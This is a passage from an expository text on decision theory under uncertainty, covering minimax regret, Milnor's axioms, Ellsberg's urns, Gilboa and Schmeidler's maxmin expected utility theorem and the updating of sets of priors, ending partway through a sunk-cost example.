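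Using regret also doesn't improve the minimax estimate of a proportion. A perfect estimate has zero loss whatever the true proportion, so regret equals loss, and the rule still selects an estimator that beats the sample proportion only when the true proportion is near 1/2. For 100,000 trials, Savage calculates that anyone who assigns less than 0.84 probability to the true proportion being between 0.4 and 0.6 should prefer the sample proportion. He accepts this as a valid objection and concludes that minimax is at best a rule of thumb.

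### Four criteria, four choices

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed another alternative in a series of short notes in 1951. His criterion scores an act by both its best and its worst payoff, with a weight α between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's optimism:

H(act) = α × highest payoff + (1 − α) × lowest payoff.

At α = 0 this criterion is maximin. In the umbrella problem, taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 10α, so the walker leaves it if α is above 1/2. The criterion uses only an act's best and worst payoffs. An act with payoffs (0, 4, 0, 0) therefore ties with one with payoffs (0, 4, 4, 4), although the second is never worse and is better in two states.

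In *Games Against Nature* (1951), the mathematician John Milnor used axioms to compare Hurwicz's criterion with Wald's maximin, Savage's minimax regret, and the principle of insufficient reason, which he named after Laplace. His chapter of the same title appeared in the collection *Decision Processes* in 1954. In the following table, each of the four criteria picks a different act.

| Act | Payoffs in the four states | Laplace: average | Wald: lowest | Hurwicz: score | Savage: largest regret |
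|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 2, 0, 1 | **1.25** | 0 | 2α | 2 |
| b | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 3 |
| c | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | **4α** | 2 |
| d | 1, 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 3α | **1** |

Hurwicz's criterion picks c whenever α is above 1/4. For Savage's column, the highest payoffs in the four states are 2, 4, 1 and 1, and act d falls 1 short in each state. Randomising cannot improve on d, because every act's regrets in the first two states add up to at least 2, so every mixture has an expected regret of at least 1 in one of those states.

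### Milnor's axioms

The disagreement might not matter if one criterion had every property a reasonable rule should have. Milnor tested this with ten axioms. In the table, "Hurwicz" means the criterion with α above 0.

| Axiom | What it requires | Laplace | Wald | Hurwicz | Savage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The criterion ranks all the acts in a table, without cycles | yes | yes | yes | yes |
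| Symmetry | Relabelling acts or states changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong domination | An act that pays more in every state ranks higher | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Continuity | If one act ranks above another in each of a series of tables, it does not rank below it in their limit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Linearity | Changing the unit or zero point of utility changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
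| Row adjunction | Adding an act does not change how the others rank | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Special row adjunction | The same, if the new act never beats the best old act in any state | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every payoff in one state changes nothing | yes | no | no | yes |
| Column duplication | Listing a state twice changes nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
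| Convexity | An even mixture of two tied acts ranks no lower than they do | yes | yes | no | yes |

Laplace's criterion violates column duplication, as splitting "no rain" in the umbrella problem showed. Wald's criterion violates column linearity, because in the three-coin example it recommends guessing "penny" without looking only when the tax and the bonus are included.

No criterion can satisfy all ten axioms. We can start to show this with two acts, one paying (0, 4) and the other (2, 2). Column linearity lets us subtract 2 from the second column, which leaves (0, 2) and (2, 0). Swapping the two states turns each act into the other, so by symmetry they tie. If we list the second state twice, the original acts become (0, 4, 4) and (2, 2, 2), which must also tie by column duplication.

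With three states, however, the other axioms give a different answer. Symmetry and row adjunction let us reorder the payoffs of a single act without changing its rank. The average of the payoffs in (0, 4, 4) is 8/3, and by reordering payoffs and subtracting constants from columns, we can show that this act ties with one that yields 8/3 in every state. Strong domination ranks the constant act above (2, 2, 2), so (0, 4, 4) must also rank above (2, 2, 2), which contradicts the earlier tie between them. The same steps work for any table, so Laplace's criterion is the only one that satisfies ordering, symmetry, strong domination, row adjunction and column linearity.

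Anyone who keeps column duplication, which seems natural for an agent who knows nothing about the states, must therefore give up another axiom. Wald's and Hurwicz's rules violate column linearity, and Savage's violates row adjunction.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces part of this axiomatic work to Herman Chernoff. Hurwicz cited Chernoff's discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group, as the source of his axioms. Nordbrock's *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (1974) lists eight desirable properties. No common criterion satisfies all eight, and an iterated form of minimax regret does so only in problems that meet further conditions. Sniedovich observes in *Wald's mighty maximin* that experts still disagree about how to choose from a table of three acts and five states.

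### Chernoff's objection to minimax regret

Chernoff argued in 1954 that failing row adjunction is a serious fault. Savage illustrated the objection with a customer who tells the butcher he will take a duck instead of a chicken because there are also geese for sale. Some invented payoffs show how this can happen when the customer does not know whether his guests have plain or rich tastes.

| | Plain tastes | Rich tastes | Largest regret without goose | Largest regret with goose |
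|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Duck | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Goose | 0 | 9 | not for sale | 10 |

If the butcher has only chicken and duck, chicken has the smaller maximum regret. Adding goose raises the best payoff for rich tastes from 5 to 9, which adds 4 to the regret of both other birds in that state. Chicken's largest regret rises to 9, while duck's stays at 6 because its largest regret is in the other state. The customer therefore switches from chicken to duck, even though he doesn't buy the goose. He may not randomise in this example, but Savage shows that the same thing can happen when randomising is allowed. Maximin on payoffs picks duck with or without the goose.

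Savage agreed that a rule with this feature could not be selecting the best available act, but replied that nobody he knew claimed it did. He also thought the behaviour could be natural in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might compromise on duck once its members learned that goose was available. This argument is weaker for a single person, whose reasons for preferring chicken to duck have not changed.

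### The sure-thing principle and a single prior

Savage's own theory avoids Chernoff's objection by requiring a ranking of acts that does not depend on which others are available. Its other central requirement is the sure-thing principle. In Savage's formal version, if two acts have the same results outside some event, the choice between them must not depend on what those shared results are.

Maximin violates this. Suppose we add a third state in which acts A and B both pay c. If c is 0, A pays (0, 100, 0) and B pays (1, 1, 0), and maximin ranks them equal because both have a worst payoff of 0. If c is 100, their worst payoffs are 0 and 1, and maximin strictly prefers B, so the ranking depends on a payoff that the agent gets either way. Minimax regret avoids this problem when only two acts are available, because both have zero regret in the third state, but its ranking of two acts can change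 when other acts are added to the menu or removed from it.

Savage connects the sure-thing principle to probability through bets. If someone would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, Savage says that the first is more probable for that person. The principle implies that adding a consolation prize, paid if some third event happens instead, never changes this preference.

Now suppose that someone considers heads on a fair coin more probable than rain. Both events include heads with rain, and removing that case from each leaves "heads and dry" more probable than "tails and rain". Adding "tails and dry" to each then makes dry weather more probable than tails. Maxmin expected utility can break this rule. The agent who valued bets on rain and on dry weather at 0.3 each would rather bet on heads than on rain, but would also rather bet on tails than on dry weather.

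With the rest of Savage's axioms, such comparisons determine a single probability for every event, and the agent ranks acts by expected utility under that one prior. The axioms do not say what the prior should be. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, illustrate the problem with a 70-year-old smoker who enters the same medical details on five websites and gets estimates of his ten-year risk of heart disease ranging from 25% to 53%. Savage's theorem may convince him to settle on one figure, but it gives him no reason to prefer 25% to 53%. They question whether it is rational to base an important decision on a figure he picked arbitrarily.

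### Hodges and Lehmann's compromise

A statistician may have a reasonable guess at the prior without trusting it completely. For this case, Hodges and Lehmann (1952) proposed what they called a restricted Bayes solution in *The Use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*. The statistician first sets a cap on the maximum risk, somewhat above the minimax risk. Among the decision rules that respect the cap, he then picks the one with the lowest average risk under the guessed prior.

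The lot-inspection problem from Wald's theory shows the effect. Suppose past deliveries suggest that 90% of lots are good. The buyer always rejects the lot if the inspected item is defective, so the only choice is how often to accept the lot when the item is sound. The last column shows what happens if only half the lots are actually good.

| Cap on risk | Chance of accepting after a sound item | Average risk if 90% of lots are good | Average risk if 50% are good |
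|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 (minimax) | 0.417 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.533 | 0.548 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 (no effect) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

A looser cap lowers the average risk if the guess is right and can raise it if the guess is wrong. The average risk cannot exceed the cap, whatever the true share of good lots. The proposal therefore answers the charge of extreme pessimism without requiring full confidence in one prior, but someone still has to choose the cap. Savage had made a similar complaint about Jacob Wolfowitz's suggestion that a person might disregard a small enough reduction in income. He wrote that the size of that reduction would be an ill-defined personal choice.

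The compromise is also closely connected with prior sets. Instead of fixing a cap, the buyer could minimise a weighted sum, λ times the average risk under the guessed prior plus 1 − λ times the maximum risk. This sum is the worst-case expected risk over the set of all mixtures of the guessed prior, with weight λ, and any other prior, with weight 1 − λ. In the inspection problem, with λ = 25/36, the set contains every probability of a good lot from 0.625 to about 0.93. All four rules in the table then tie for the lowest worst-case expected risk, and the buyer uses the cap to choose between them.

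## Sets of priors from Ellsberg's urns to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, 1961 to 1989

Savage's axioms commit an agent to a single prior. He offered them as principles that a reasonable person would want to follow after thinking them over. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, described simple bets on which many reasonable people break the axioms and still want to after reflection. In the 1980s, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler found weaker axioms that permit these choices. They proved that anyone who obeys the weaker axioms ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors.

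### Ellsberg's urns

An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A player will draw one ball at random and can bet on its colour for a prize of $100.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The player chooses between bets on "red" and "black", and then between bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Ellsberg found that people very often choose "red" and then "black or yellow", the two bets with known probabilities of winning, 1/3 and 2/3.

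No single prior fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, someone who maximises expected utility prefers "red" to "black" only if r > b, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" only if b + y > r + y. Subtracting y from both sides of the second inequality gives b > r, which contradicts the first. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, yet changing that shared payoff from $0 to $100 reverses the preference.

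Ellsberg also described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people don't care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they prefer the 50–50 urn for a bet on either colour. If their choices revealed probabilities, red and black would each have a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn, although the two must add up to 1. Frank Knight had imagined the same comparison in 1921. He thought someone who did not know the proportion would have to bet as if the colours were equally likely, but Ellsberg's respondents did not. Their reluctance to bet on the unknown urn fell only a little when they could first draw one or two balls of each colour from it.

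Ellsberg put these questions to economists and statisticians informally, with imaginary prizes and plenty of time to reconsider. Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms, while Jacob Marschak cheerfully broke them. Savage, when Ellsberg last tested him, also broke them and stood by his choices. This method suits Ellsberg's claim, which is about what people endorse on reflection, but it gives little evidence of how common such choices are. Hill reports that later experiments confirmed the tendency to prefer the known urn, but that people tend to prefer the unknown urn when there are ten possible colours instead of two.

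### A prior set that fits the choices

The rules that Milnor compared do not explain the common choices either. Each of the four bets pays $0 at worst and $100 at best, so maximin and Hurwicz's criterion rank them all equally. Minimax regret also ranks the two bets in each pair equally, because one has a regret of $100 if the ball is red and the other has the same regret if it is black.

These rules assume complete ignorance, and Ellsberg points out that the player is not completely ignorant. The player knows that the probability of red is exactly 1/3. What the player lacks is a good basis for choosing among the distributions

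(1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), with λ between 0 and 2/3,

where λ is the probability of black. Ellsberg calls this condition ambiguity. It depends on how much information a person has, how reliable it is and whether its sources agree.

If winning the prize has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0, the expected utilities over this set are as follows.

| Bet | Expected utility | Lowest value | Where it is lowest |
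|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | any λ |
| Black | λ | 0 | λ = 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − λ | 1/3 | λ = 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | any λ |

Maxmin expected utility therefore picks "red" from the first pair and "black or yellow" from the second, as most people do. The imagined opponent makes all sixty balls yellow if the player bets on "black", and makes them all black if the player bets on "red or yellow". No single urn is the worst for both bets, which is why no single prior gives the same result.

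Ellsberg's own rule was less extreme. He assumed the player has a best estimate of the probabilities and a degree of confidence in it, ρ, between 0 and 1. The score of a bet is ρ times its expected utility under the estimate, plus 1 − ρ times its lowest expected utility over the set. If the estimate gives each colour a probability of 1/3 and ρ is 1/4, "black" scores 1/12 and "red or yellow" scores 5/12, while the other two bets still score 1/3 and 2/3. The rule produces the common choices for any ρ below 1. Ellsberg says that people who choose this way act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates, but don't expect the worst.

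This weighted sum has the same form as the one related to Hodges and Lehmann's compromise, so it is also maxmin expected utility, with a smaller set of priors. When ρ is 1/4, the probability of black in that set ranges from 1/12 to 7/12.

### Acts with lotteries as outcomes

Ellsberg gave no axioms for his rule, so it was hard to tell what else someone who followed it would be committed to. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave axioms for the maxmin rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which they published in a journal in 1989.

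Gilboa and Schmeidler used a setting that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann had introduced in 1963, which separates two kinds of uncertainty. The states of nature have no given probabilities, like the possible winners of a horse race. Each state leads to a lottery with known probabilities, like a spin of a roulette wheel. An act f assigns a lottery f(s) to each state s, and a constant act assigns the same lottery to every state.

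Two acts f and g can be mixed state by state. In state s, the act αf + (1 − α)g gives the lottery f(s) with probability α and the lottery g(s) with probability 1 − α. For example, an even mixture of the bets on black and on yellow pays nothing if the ball is red and gives a 50% chance of $100 if it is black or yellow.

### The axioms

In the table, f ≽ g means the agent likes f at least as much as g, f ≻ g means the agent strictly prefers f to g, and f ∼ g means the agent is indifferent between them. The weights α and β lie strictly between 0 and 1.

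| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | The agent can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive | f ≽ g or g ≽ f; if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h |
| Certainty-independence | Mixing two acts with the same constant act does not change how they rank | for constant h: f ≻ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h |
| Continuity | No act is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it always decides the matter | if f ≻ g ≻ h, then αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h for some α and β |
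| Monotonicity | An act whose lottery is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall | if f(s) ≽ g(s) for every s, then f ≽ g |
| Uncertainty aversion | A mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either | if f ∼ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f |
| Non-degeneracy | The agent is not indifferent between all acts | f ≻ g for some f and g |

Of the six axioms, certainty-independence was new, Schmeidler had introduced uncertainty aversion in earlier work, and the other four are standard. Milnor's convexity axiom is uncertainty aversion with equal weights. None of the six corresponds to Milnor's symmetry axiom, so an agent may treat red, whose share of the balls is known, differently from black.

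### What certainty-independence gives up

The usual independence axiom has the same form as certainty-independence but lets h be any act. In a 1961 reply to Ellsberg, Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to argue that the common choices are mistaken. Under plan A, the player gets the bet on "red" if the coin lands heads and the bet on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. Under plan B, the player gets "black" for heads and "red or yellow" for tails. Someone who makes the common choices prefers plan A's bet however the coin lands, and so seems bound to prefer plan A. Yet both plans give an even chance of $100 whatever colour the ball is.

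In Anscombe and Aumann's setting, the two plans are the same act, so no agent can prefer one to the other. Full independence would require a strict preference for plan A, so anyone who accepts that axiom must give up the common choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler instead give up full independence, because it leaves no room for hedging. The bets in plan B have lowest expected utilities of 0 and 1/3, but "black" does badly when there are few black balls and "red or yellow" when there are many, so an even mixture of them is worth 1/2 for every λ. The bets in plan A have known odds, so mixing them gains nothing.

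The same thing happens when the player mixes "red" and "black" with a third bet.

| | Alone | Mixed evenly with a sure 50% chance of the prize | Mixed evenly with a bet on yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/6 |
| Black | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

A constant act contains no bet on the composition of the urn, so mixing with it hedges nothing, and the bet on red is still preferred to the bet on black. Mixing with the bet on yellow reverses the ranking because it hedges the bet on black. Certainty-independence rules out a reversal only when the added act is constant. Gilboa and Schmeidler also argue that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than one with an arbitrary act, and are therefore less likely to reverse their preference.

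Under uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either one. The bets on black and on yellow both have a lowest expected utility of 0, but an even mixture of them has an expected utility of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for every λ, which makes it as good as the bet on red. A player with a single prior gains nothing from the mixture, since its expected utility is the average of the two bets' expected utilities. As in the guessing problem with two states, the mixture guarantees 1/3 only if the opponent must choose the composition before seeing which bet the lottery selects.

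Spreading bets does not always hedge them. Suppose that two urns contain black and white balls, and that the probability of black in each lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If a win has utility 1 and a loss has utility 0, a bet on black in either urn has a lowest expected utility of 0.3. Mixing it evenly with a bet on white in the same urn raises this value to 0.5, but mixing it evenly with a bet on black in the other urn leaves it at 0.3, because the opponent can set the probability of black to 0.3 in both urns. This calculation uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's way of combining two sets of priors, which multiplies each prior in one set by each prior in the other and then includes all weighted averages of the products.

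### The theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a preference satisfies the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u on lotteries and a non-empty credal set C such that

f ≽ g if and only if min over p in C of Σ p(s)u(f(s)) ≥ min over p in C of Σ p(s)u(g(s)).

If there are infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum, and the probabilities in C need only be finitely additive, meaning that the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities.

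The utility function is unique except for its unit and zero point, and the credal set is unique exactly when non-degeneracy also holds. If non-degeneracy fails, the agent is indifferent between all acts, so the utility function is constant and any credal set represents the agent's preferences.

Because the set is unique, an observer could in principle work it out from choices. Suppose a player is indifferent between the bet on red and a lottery with a 1/3 chance of the prize, and between the bet on "black or yellow" and a lottery with a 2/3 chance. Every prior in the player's set must then give red a probability of exactly 1/3. If the player is also indifferent between the bet on black and a lottery with a 0.1 chance, and likewise for yellow, the lowest probability of each of those colours is 0.1. These four comparisons determine the whole set, in which the probability of black runs from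 0.1 to about 0.57.

### How the proof works

It is easy to check that the maxmin rule satisfies the axioms, but harder to derive a set of priors from them.

For constant acts, certainty-independence is the ordinary independence axiom, because h may be any constant act. A theorem of von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then gives the utility function u for lotteries. By continuity and monotonicity, every act is exactly as good as some constant act, and we call that constant act's utility the act's score. Monotonicity also implies that the score depends only on the utilities the act gives in each state. We can therefore write the score as I(a), where a is the list of those utilities.

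The axioms give I four properties:

- It is monotone: if a is at least as high as b in every state, then I(a) ≥ I(b).
- It is positively homogeneous: I(ka) = kI(a) for any positive number k.
- It is additive in constants: adding c to every entry of a raises the score by c.
- It is superadditive: I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b).

Homogeneity and additivity in constants follow from certainty-independence. Mixing an act with a constant act of utility 0 scales down all the act's utilities by the same factor, and the utility of the equally good constant act scales down by that factor too. Mixing with a constant act of any other utility also shifts both by the same amount.

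Superadditivity follows from uncertainty aversion. If I(a) = I(b), an even mixture scores at least as much as either, so I(½a + ½b) ≥ ½I(a) + ½I(b). Doubling both sides gives I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b). If a scores more than b, we add a constant to b until they tie, apply the same argument, and then subtract the constant. For the bets on black and on yellow, I(a) + I(b) is 0, but I(a + b) is 2/3.

For each list b, Gilboa and Schmeidler now look for a prior under which b has an expected utility of exactly I(b) and every other list a has an expected utility of at least I(a). If such a prior exists for every list, then I(b) is the minimum expected utility of b over all these priors.

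By adding a constant and rescaling, we can assume that I(b) = 1. Consider two collections of utility lists:

- D₁ contains every list that scores more than 1.
- D₂ contains every list that is nowhere higher than some weighted average of b and the constant list (1, 1, ..., 1).

Both collections are convex, and D₁ is convex because I is superadditive and homogeneous. They do not overlap. Since I is homogeneous and additive in constants, any weighted average of b and the constant list scores exactly 1, and by monotonicity no lower list can score more.

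When two convex collections of this kind do not overlap, a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates them. It gives each state a weight, such that the weighted sum is at least 1 for every list in D₁ and at most 1 for every list in D₂. The constant list lies on the boundary, so the weights add up to 1. A list with 0 in one state and 1 in all the others belongs to D₂, so its weighted sum is at most 1, and the weight on the state with 0 therefore cannot be negative. The weights are thus probabilities, and they form the required prior.

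In Ellsberg's urn, this construction gives the prior (1/3, 0, 2/3) for the bet on black and (1/3, 2/3, 0) for the bet on "red or yellow". The credal set C contains the priors for all lists, along with their weighted averages and boundary points.

A separating hyperplane also shows that C is unique. If two different credal sets represented the same preference, one would contain a prior outside the other, and the hyperplane would give an act f with a lower minimum expected utility over that set than over the other. A constant act exactly as good as f has the same utility under every prior, so its utility cannot equal both minimums.

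### Wald's rule as the case with every prior

As the umbrella problem showed, maximin is maxmin expected utility with a credal set that contains every prior over the states. Wald's minimax rule is the same criterion when the utility of a decision rule in each state is minus its risk. In the inspection problem, if q is the probability of a bad lot, the rule of accepting the lot when the inspected item is sound has an average risk of 0.1 + 1.4q. If q can be anything from 0 to 1, the highest average risk is 1.5, which is also the rule's maximum risk over the states.

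A smaller set of priors can change the decision. If the buyer is sure that the probability of a bad lot is at most 0.5, the rule "accept if the item is sound" has a highest average risk of 0.8, while "always reject" still has 1. The buyer now prefers to follow the inspection, although "always reject" has the lowest maximum risk of the four unrandomised rules. In Ellsberg's urn, a set containing every distribution over the three colours would give all four bets a value of 0, because each bet loses on some colour.

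Gilboa and Schmeidler write that their axioms imply Wald's criterion if C is the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem. But the axioms guarantee only that some credal set C represents the agent's choices, and a Bayesian with a single prior satisfies them all too. To get Wald's criterion, the statistician must also decide to include in C every distribution that might be true.

### What the theorem leaves open

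The theorem does not determine which set of priors an agent should use. Any non-empty credal set gives preferences that satisfy the first five axioms, including one in which red has a probability of 0.9 although the player has counted thirty red balls out of ninety. The axioms require the agent's choices to be consistent with each other without requiring them to fit the evidence. This gap is easy to miss in Ellsberg's urn because the terms of the bet suggest an obvious set. For the smoker with conflicting estimates of his risk of heart disease, the theorem does not determine whether his set should cover the whole range of estimates, part of it, or more.

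Hill notes that many economists define the set of priors as whatever set the theorem derives from a person's choices. On this view, the set summarises the choices, so it cannot justify them. It is also disputed whether the set expresses the person's beliefs or their attitude to uncertainty.

The theorem shows that anyone who accepts the axioms must also accept the maxmin rule, but it does not show that anyone ought to accept the axioms. Gilboa and Schmeidler offer the rule only as one conceivable explanation of Ellsberg's observations. A Bayesian can reject the weakening of independence for Raiffa's reason, and others may reject uncertainty aversion. Some of Ellsberg's respondents preferred "black" to "red" and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", and he thought their choices no less reasonable than the common ones. The maxmin rule cannot produce this pattern if red has a probability of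 exactly 1/3, because the lowest probability of black would have to be above 1/3 and the highest below 1/3.

The common choices are also consistent with rules other than maxmin. One such rule applies Hurwicz's idea to a set of priors, scoring each bet by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utility. It also picks "red" and "black or yellow" whenever the lowest value gets more than half the weight, but it can violate uncertainty aversion. Schmeidler's earlier model replaces the prior with a function that need not be additive, so black and yellow can each have a value of 0 while "black or yellow" has 2/3. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any act that has the highest expected utility under at least one prior in the set, so it allows either bet in each of Ellsberg's pairs.

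Hill describes the maxmin rule as keeping a complete ranking of acts but giving up the sure-thing principle. Truman Bewley's 1986 rule keeps the sure-thing principle but gives up the complete ranking. Under his rule, an agent prefers one act to another only if its expected utility is higher under every prior in the set, so the agent can't rank the acts in either of Ellsberg's pairs. Critics have argued that either departure from Savage leads to bad results when an agent makes several decisions over time, and Hill considers this the main dispute between Bayesians and their opponents.

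## Inconsistent plans when a set of priors is updated, 1993 to 2009

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem covers a single choice, made before any evidence arrives. When evidence does arrive, an agent with one prior can simply update it by Bayes' rule and keep maximising expected utility. An agent with a set of priors can update every prior in the set the same way, but in Ellsberg's three-colour urn this leads it to make a plan that it no longer wants to follow after the update.

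### The reversal

As before, the player gives red a probability of 1/3 and black a probability λ that can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Suppose she has to choose between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", and winning has a utility of 1. Before she commits herself, someone draws the ball and tells her whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it is not, she can still choose between red and black, and Bayes' rule gives

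P(red | not yellow) = (1/3)/(1/3 + λ) and P(black | not yellow) = λ/(1/3 + λ).

As λ rises from 0 to 2/3, the probability of red falls from 1 to 1/3 and the probability of black rises from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet | Lowest expected utility before the draw | Lowest expected utility after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

Before the draw, her best plan is to bet on black if the ball turns out not to be yellow. Once she learns that it is not yellow, she prefers to bet on red. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. She had already taken this news into account when she made the plan, and both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow.

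The switch happens because the payoff on yellow initially offsets the risk that there are few black balls. Fewer black balls mean more yellow ones, so "black or yellow" wins on 60 balls whatever the mixture. Before the draw, the imagined opponent has to pick one composition for the whole problem and gains nothing by replacing black balls with yellow ones. Once yellow is ruled out, the opponent picks again and can make the bet on black certain to lose by choosing an urn without black balls.

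A player who does not foresee the switch can lose in every state. Suppose she holds "red or yellow" and pays 0.1 to exchange it for "black or yellow", which raises her lowest expected utility from 1/3 to about 0.57. If she then learns that the ball is not yellow, she pays another 0.1 to exchange black for red. She ends up with her original bet, less 0.1 if the ball is yellow and 0.2 if it is not. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi defends people who make Ellsberg's common choices but agrees with their critics that this kind of naivety is irrational.

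### Why the sure-thing principle prevents it

To derive an agent's preference between two acts after it learns E, Savage gave both acts the same payoffs wherever E is false and took the agent's preference between them before it learns E. This works only if the preference does not depend on what those shared payoffs are, as the sure-thing principle requires. Ellsberg's two pairs of bets showed that the preference does depend on them for bets on his urn.

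Siniscalchi distinguishes two properties that expected utility agents have but maxmin agents cannot always combine. Under consequentialism, preferences depend only on what can still happen, not on payoffs from branches that did not occur. Under dynamic consistency, the agent is willing to carry out the plan she judged best at the start. Together, the two properties are equivalent to the sure-thing principle plus Savage's way of updating, so anyone who violates the principle must give up at least one of them in some problems. Siniscalchi calls this result a folk theorem, known to specialists well before the 2009 argument.

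### Ways of updating

An agent who updates every prior keeps consequentialism but gives up dynamic consistency. She can still avoid sure losses by predicting her own later choices and treating them as a constraint. Siniscalchi quotes the economist Robert Strotz, who described such a person in the 1950s as choosing "the best plan among those he will actually follow".

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating ambiguous beliefs* (1993) keeps Savage's method but fixes the shared payoff in advance. In their pessimistic version, the agent fills in the best possible payoff wherever the news is false, as if she had just missed it. For a set of priors like the one in the urn example, this means keeping only the priors that gave the news the highest probability. The news "not yellow" was certain if λ was 2/3, so the player keeps only that prior. Red now has a probability of 1/3 and black 2/3, and she follows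 her plan.

But the same rule causes a reversal when the bets on red and black pay nothing on yellow. She prefers red beforehand, by 1/3 to 0, and black afterwards. Under this rule, a single draw that is not yellow is also enough to convince her that the urn never contained any yellow balls.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's *Recursive multiple-priors* (2003) instead restricts the prior set. They call a set rectangular if it contains every combination of one prior's probabilities for the possible news with any other priors' probabilities after that news. The opponent then gains nothing by picking again, because the original set already contains every such combination. Updating every prior therefore keeps the agent's plans consistent, provided that the agent receives news in the order for which the set is rectangular.

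The urn's natural set of priors is not rectangular. "Not yellow" is certain when λ = 2/3, and red is certain after "not yellow" when λ = 0. A rectangular set must also include a prior that combines these and makes red certain, although only 30 of the 90 balls are red. Adding all such combinations makes the probability of red range from 1/9 to 1. The lowest expected utility of "black or yellow" is then 0, while that of "red or yellow" is still 1/3. The player's later choice now agrees with her plan, but only because she no longer makes the common choice in Ellsberg's second pair.

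A smaller set does not help her. The probability of red is the probability of "not yellow" times the probability of red given "not yellow". If every combination of these two factors must multiply to 1/3, neither can vary, and the set contains only one prior. A rectangular set that matches the count of red balls therefore leaves no ambiguity for this urn and this news. Even so, Siniscalchi reports that economists had used Epstein and Schneider's approach more than any other in applications.

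Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff's *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) gives up consequentialism. Their rules discard enough priors that the plan that was best at the start is still best to follow after the news. One of these rules keeps as many priors as it can, and at the urn it discards only those with λ below 1/6. The lowest probability of black after the news is then 1/3, the same as the lowest probability of red, so the player has no reason to switch from black to red. If the bets had paid nothing on yellow, her plan would have been to bet on red and she would have kept every prior. Her beliefs after the news therefore depend on payoffs she can no longer get.

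### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) use these difficulties to argue against the whole approach. They argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's common choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information or letting a sunk cost affect a decision. They also argue that the "beliefs" in these theories are not beliefs as economists understand them, because the theories lack a useful notion of updating. They think people make Ellsberg's choices by misapplying habits that serve them well where someone can manipulate the odds.

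Siniscalchi's reply sets out both of their main cases in detail. (In their urn the number of black balls is known; the colours here follow Ellsberg's.) In the information case, prizes are worth 10 and the player updates every prior. She can choose between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" now, or first hear whether the ball is yellow. If she chooses now, she takes "black or yellow", whose lowest expected payoff is 6.67. She knows that if she waits and the ball is not yellow, she will bet on red. At the start, waiting is therefore equivalent to choosing "red or yellow", whose lowest expected payoff is 3.33. So she refuses to hear the news although it is free, and would pay up to 3.33 to avoid it.

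In the sunk-cost case, an agent who follows Hanany and Klibanoff bets on red or black for a prize of 10 if the ball is not yellow. If it is yellow, she gets 10 if she paid 3 in advance and nothing otherwise.

| Plan | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Pay 3, then bet on black | 3.67 |
| Pay 3, then bet on red | 0.33 |
| Pay nothing, then bet on red | 3.33 |
| Pay nothing, then bet on black | 0 |

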